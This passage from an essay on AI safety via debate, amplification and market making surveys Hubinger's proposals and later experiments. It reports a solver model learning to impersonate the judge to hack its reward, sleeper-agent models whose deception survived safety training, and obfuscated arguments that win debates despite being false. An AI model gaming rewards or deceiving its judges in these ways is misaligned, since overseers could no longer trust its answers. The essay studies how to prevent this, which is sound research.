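| Debate with transparency tools | The strategy most likely to win, honest or not | The second debater has to argue for things it does not believe | Self-play, which worked well in Go but here needs human judges | Up to NEXP in theory |
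| Amplification with an auxiliary RL objective | HCH if the reward fades to zero | The reward encourages M to influence people and plan ahead | Imitation and reward, though the gains may fade with the reward | That of HCH if the reward fades to zero |
| Amplification alongside RL | HCH, if HCH can predict the agent | The agent may do harm during training | Imitation and prediction, at the cost of training two models | That of HCH |

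### Regrouping the eleven

In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah described most of the eleven proposals as combinations of a few parts. Seven pair a recursive method for outer alignment with a method for making the model robust. The recursive methods are debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, in which a human, helped by a model, teaches the next model what to value. The robustness methods are transparency tools, relaxed adversarial training and intermittent oversight by a competent supervisor. Two more combine a non-recursive method with a robustness method, and the other two avoid the problem by restricting what the AI does or learns about.

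The tenth proposal is one of the seven, classified as amplification plus relaxed adversarial training. The February scheme fits less neatly because it combines two of the three recursive methods and uses both transparency tools and relaxed adversarial training.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, wondered why Hubinger had chosen these eleven when recombining their parts could produce many more. He described the recursive methods as different ways of using Amp(M) to train the next version of M. That version can imitate Amp(M), seek its approval, maximise a reward function that Amp(M) specifies, or try to win debates against it. In these terms, the February scheme trains M by imitation and debate at once, except that Amp(M) is on both sides of the debate.

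Ngo also placed the proposals along six dimensions, including how much they rely on high-quality human supervision and how much they depend on AIs competing with each other. Imitative amplification needs the most supervision, since a person has to supply a good answer at every step, while debate is strongly adversarial. Annealing moves Hubinger's scheme between these two positions. A commenter on Ngo's post thought that a human judge could only follow debates up to a certain difficulty, and suggested using imitative amplification to make the judge more capable. Hubinger's procedure already does this by having Amp(M) decide who wins.

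## What was built and what was left behind

No published experiment appears to have used Hubinger's procedure. Five other pages on the forum link to *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, but none is an implementation. Two are later posts by Hubinger, one maps the field's main concepts, one is a comment, and one is an issue of Shah's newsletter. Shah originally planned to omit the post because its details confused him.

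Hubinger remained open to the idea after he moved on. In June 2020 he published a second proposal based on debate, *AI safety via market making*, and suggested in a footnote working out how to combine the two proposals. But in an interview that year he assessed amplification and debate separately, and said he worked most on imitative amplification with a catastrophe penalty.

### From debate to a market

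Market making keeps an adversary but uses M to predict what a human will believe at the end of a discussion. A second model, Adv, looks for arguments that will change the prediction. The procedure for a yes-or-no question Q is as follows.

1. M reads Q and the arguments so far, and predicts p_t, the probability that the human will finally say yes.
2. Adv, which can put questions to M, writes the argument that it expects to move M's next prediction furthest from p_t.
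3. The argument joins the transcript, and the procedure returns to step 1 until M's predictions stop changing.
4. The human reads the transcript and gives a final probability, p*.

Each prediction and each argument then has its own loss:

L_M = −p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t)

L_Adv = −|p_{t+1} − p_t|

Suppose Q is "Should I go to Bali next week?" and M's first prediction is 0.7. Adv points out that the traveller has no passport, and M's prediction drops to 0.15, which earns Adv a reward of 0.55. Nothing else moves M's prediction much, and the human's final answer is 0.1. M's loss is 1.12 for its first prediction and 0.34 for its second. Over many questions, M's first prediction should move closer to the human's final answer. Developers then keep M and discard Adv.

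The name comes from prediction markets, where a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens. At a price of 0.7, a "no" share costs 30 cents. A trader who knows about the passport can buy "no" shares and then tell everyone, which makes each share worth 85 cents. Traders profit most from the argument that other traders least expect, so a price that no trader can move already reflects all the arguments.

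Adv must not plan more than one step at a time. If it planned ahead, it could first praise Bali's beaches, pushing M up to 0.95, and then mention the passport, earning 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05 instead of 0.55. Market making therefore needs the one-step myopia that Hubinger hoped would be easier to check.

The human no longer writes arguments, as they did in the February scheme, but still oversees both models with M's help. Each argument comes with a snapshot of Adv that a later Adv can question and inspect. This could expose lies by Adv but not deception by M, the model that people will use, so the overseer must check M separately.

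Hubinger thought market making would at least match debate, because it considers every persuasive argument, not just those for the two most convincing answers. One commenter disagreed, saying that after ten arguments, the model M can at best predict what someone would believe after reading ten arguments. A ten-step debate, if it works as its supporters hope, gives the answer a person would reach by inspecting a whole tree of claims, which has 1,024 endpoints if every claim splits in two.

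Experiments on market making have so far left out the training. Holmes built a toy version for a 2024 course, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, and showed that openly available language models could play both M and Adv. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), who credit the idea to Holmes, prompted sixteen models to play the two roles for up to ten rounds on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. For the Qwen models, M's final answers were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than its first ones. For the GPT models, the average change ranged from a one-point loss to a gain of less than three points.

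The stopping rule in this experiment was loose. M counted as settled once its last three predictions lay within 0.2 of each other, so it could alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, changing its answer each time, and still count as settled. More importantly, no human took part, and M never learned to anticipate the arguments, which is the proposal's purpose.

Hubinger has since joined the AI company Anthropic as a safety researcher. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examined how people could use predictive models safely by choosing carefully what to ask them to predict. This continues one idea from market making, where M also only makes predictions. In an online comment, Hubinger rejected the idea that public debates filter out weak arguments: "Lots of things sound good in a debate but break down under careful analysis". The comment was about people, not training,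 but it fits his earlier worry that false claims can be easier to defend.

### Training models to win debates

Other researchers trained language models to debate without a human on either side. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described a design in which the debaters learn by self-play and the judge learns from questions with known answers. The judge reads one continuous dialogue and does not have to settle on a single decisive point. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle but some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve.

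Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate questions about short stories. The judge could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. The training used a version of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

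This result gives little evidence about whether debate makes a model's own answers better. The experiment assigned the sides, so the model defended wrong answers half the time. The story was also hidden from the judge, which gave the debaters something to reveal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Julian Michael later raised another problem in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When both answers are wrong, it is unclear how to choose between them and still push the model in the right direction. Hubinger's procedure would often face this problem early in training.

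*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems, removed the assigned answers and the hidden information. The judge, which was not trained during the experiment, gave eight verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

Without a critic, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. I find this more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the right answers are unknown.

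The researchers also prompted the solver to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. But a prompted instruction is easier to override than learned behavior, and they left tests on models that have learned to misbehave for future work. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and the models' deception survived safety training. A test on models like these would come closer to what Hubinger wanted from debate in 2020.

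It remains unclear how much the critic has to learn. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, critics that did not train brought no improvement over having no critic at all. Arcadia Alignment (2026), in *Debate With Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, found almost the opposite. This research group imitated the effect of training by generating many outputs and favouring those that won. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. If one ranks N outputs from worst to best and keeps the best of n random draws, the output with rank r is chosen with probability

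(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 outputs and ten draws, the best one has an 18% chance, compared with 2% for a single draw.

Adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate on programming problems and formal proofs, where selecting for the judge's approval alone had reduced accuracy. Selecting better criticisms improved accuracy hardly any further. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia did not consider them conclusive. Reinforcement learning can also gradually build up a trick that the model would never have tried, which selection cannot do. But if the result held in real training, Hubinger's procedure could get much of debate's benefit from a fixed critic, without rewarding M for winning as the second speaker.

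How much criticism helps also depends on the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of critic and judge models on programming and logic puzzles, without training them. Criticism helped the judge in three pairs, raising a score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. In Hubinger's procedure, Amp(M) is both critic and judge, so the critic has no general advantage. The critic could still help by taking time to find a flaw that the judge can then check quickly.

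Keeping a person as judge may be wise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar scientific topics. Hearing from a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. The people judged without an AI assistant, so the study does not show how well Amp(M) would judge.

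### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

These debates lasted only a few turns. In a longer debate, a debater might win with a false argument because nobody can say where it goes wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048, which nobody has factored, is prime. The debater splits the possible divisors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent knows that RSA-2048 isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without finding its factors. But to refute the argument, the opponent must name the range that contains the divisor, and a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

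Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test. Other questions have no such test. An economist, for example, may be confident that a forecast is wrong without knowing which of its hundred assumptions is wrong. The judge can't reject every long argument either, because some true conclusions need one.

In Hubinger's procedure, an obfuscated argument could corrupt two training signals. It would win the debate reward, and since Amp(M) wrote it, the imitation loss would train M to repeat it. Transparency tools might reveal that M does not believe its own conclusion, but they could not find an error that M itself has not found. Annealing the reward away would remove the incentive to produce such arguments, though M might already have learned to produce them.

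Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a solution. As Guan and Hou (2026) explain in *When Debate Fails*, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the example, it can give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing the divisor. If the prover cannot factor the number either, it does not know which estimate to attack.

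The theory guarantees that honesty wins only if small changes in the estimates do not drastically change the conclusion. The argument about RSA-2048 fails this condition. If every range is certain to contain no divisor, the number is certainly prime. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing one, the probability that none does is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

A correct argument with the same structure would also fall outside the guarantee.

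Guan and Hou tried to train language models with one to eight billion parameters to play this game, using reading comprehension questions. They trained the estimator on the squared error of its probabilities and the prover with reinforcement learning. Neither improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's rewards stayed mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim.

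Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. I doubt their experiment can show this, because the prover hardly changed during training, so they never observed a skilled one. They also did not test obfuscated arguments. Small models that cannot split a claim sensibly would fail under almost any protocol. The experiment does show that a theorem about ideal players does not guarantee that training will produce them. Shah had the same concern about Hubinger's procedure.

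### The four parts compared

Hubinger's scheme has four main parts, and none of these later experiments used more than one of them.

| Work | Debaters are human-and-model teams | M imitates the team | Zero-sum reward for winning | Players inspect each other's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's proposal (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | No | No | Yes, in effect: r and 1 − r | No |
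| Arcadia Alignment | No | No | Yes, but by selecting outputs, not training | No |
| Guan and Hou | No | No | No: the estimator learns to give accurate probabilities | No |
| Gho and colleagues | No | No | No: prompting only | No |

The human time required is a likely reason for leaving out the human-and-model teams. Arcadia's method took about 52,500 model calls per question. If a person spent five minutes on each, one question would take 4,375 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Hubinger's procedure would need far fewer answers per question, and not all of them from a human, but training would still involve a great many questions.

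Without the teams, M has no amplified answers to imitate. Guan and Hou did penalise the prover for drifting too far from the original model, which resembles Hubinger's option of maximising the reward under a constraint. But Hubinger's constraint would keep M close to a human who keeps getting better help.

Later work departs most from Hubinger's plan on inspection. In the DeepMind experiment, each player reasons before writing, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.
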